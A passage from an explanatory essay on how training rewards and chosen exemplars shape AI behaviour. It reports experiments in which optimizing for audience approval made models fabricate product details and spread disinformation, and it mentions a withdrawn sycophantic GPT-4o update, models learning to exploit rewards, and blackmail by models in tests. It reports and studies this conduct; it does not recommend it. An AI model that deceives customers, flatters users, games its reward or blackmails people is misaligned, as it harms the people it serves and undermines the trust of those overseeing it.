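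| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Across both kinds of training, faults became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. The training also worked when the judges were real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons.

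However, the paper's headline percentages make the effects look larger than they are. Its "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is Llama's increase from 2.3% to 2.6%, or from roughly 23 to 27 of 1,024 pitches. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar traits instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but on average campaign disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

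The pressure on the models was also mild. Picking the winner of two messages can at most double any message's probability, so a model that copied the winners exactly could at most double its rate of any fault. Qwen's disinformation in posts nearly tripled, so fine-tuning must have done more than copy the winners. Months of reinforcement learning against sales figures could apply much more pressure. But the simulated customers had no way to check a claim, and El and Zou point out that real users can recognize and punish some fabrications.

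The experiment supports the direction of the sales calculation, but it had no KL penalty, so it can't test the figure of $2.9\beta$. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is a commercial example of the same problem. Kutasov and colleagues likewise don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in training that encourages it.

The company that curates a model's training examples may not control the reward used to train it later. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune an OpenAI model through the company's public service, the service rejected their election data. They report no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract attention.

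### Who chooses the examples

Someone has to decide which examples are good, and a few judgments can affect a large amount of training data. In *Safety Pretraining*, GPT-4's ratings of 10,000 texts influenced how 600 billion tokens were treated. Letting a model trained on raters' preferences choose the examples doesn't avoid the problem. When Kutasov and colleagues used such a model to select transcripts, the results were even worse than when they kept only those in which the assistant resisted temptation. They believe the model was a poor judge of how an assistant should behave in that situation.

 

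Anthropic at least publishes its standard, a constitution whose lead authors are Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith and whose listed contributors include several Claude models. Anthropic argues that publication lets people see which behavior it intends and respond to it. Publishing a standard is better than hiding it in a filter, but most people who use Claude had no part in writing the document. Written standards can also conflict. Semafor gives the example of an AI told to lie. Tice and colleagues leave open which values developers should choose. A majority vote wouldn't settle the question, as the 1958 poll on interracial marriage shows.

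Exemplars have an advantage over rules because people who would never agree on a definition of honesty might still agree on which colleague is honest. A record of her work also contains details that no rulebook lists. Graders can't distinguish between most of the choices an assistant makes, so her habits would shape much of the behavior of an assistant trained to imitate her.

But her record covers only the circumstances she met. If most of her customers needed the product, honesty lost her few sales, and a colleague who would exaggerate as soon as sales fell could have the same record. Selecting clean records can't distinguish between them. Written examples can include the temptation, as the most effective ones in these studies did, but a fictional character gives up no commission by refusing. Such a story shows what its writer approves of, not that anyone has lived up to it. That may matter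 less for a model, which has no commission to lose either. For a model, the comparable pressure comes from the reward in later training.

Even exemplary salespeople can't show an AI how to handle some of the situations it faces, such as talking to a million customers at once or deciding whether to accept retraining. The fall in blackmail after training on unrelated stories is encouraging evidence that good examples can carry over to new situations. But Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations their tests don't cover.

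It is also unclear whether a model can learn from what people say what they would endorse on reflection. Speech is also behavior, and people often say what their audience wants to hear. Researchers could ask people for a judgment, ask again after they have had time to think and hear objections, and test whether a model can predict the second answer from the first. Success would show that the model can predict what people conclude on reflection, though those conclusions could still be wrong.

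The model would also have to act on what it had learned. After training on the constitution, Anthropic's experimental models gave one answer when asked what Claude thinks and another when asked what "you" think, and Kutasov and colleagues found that the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn a standard as a fact about a character without fully adopting it.
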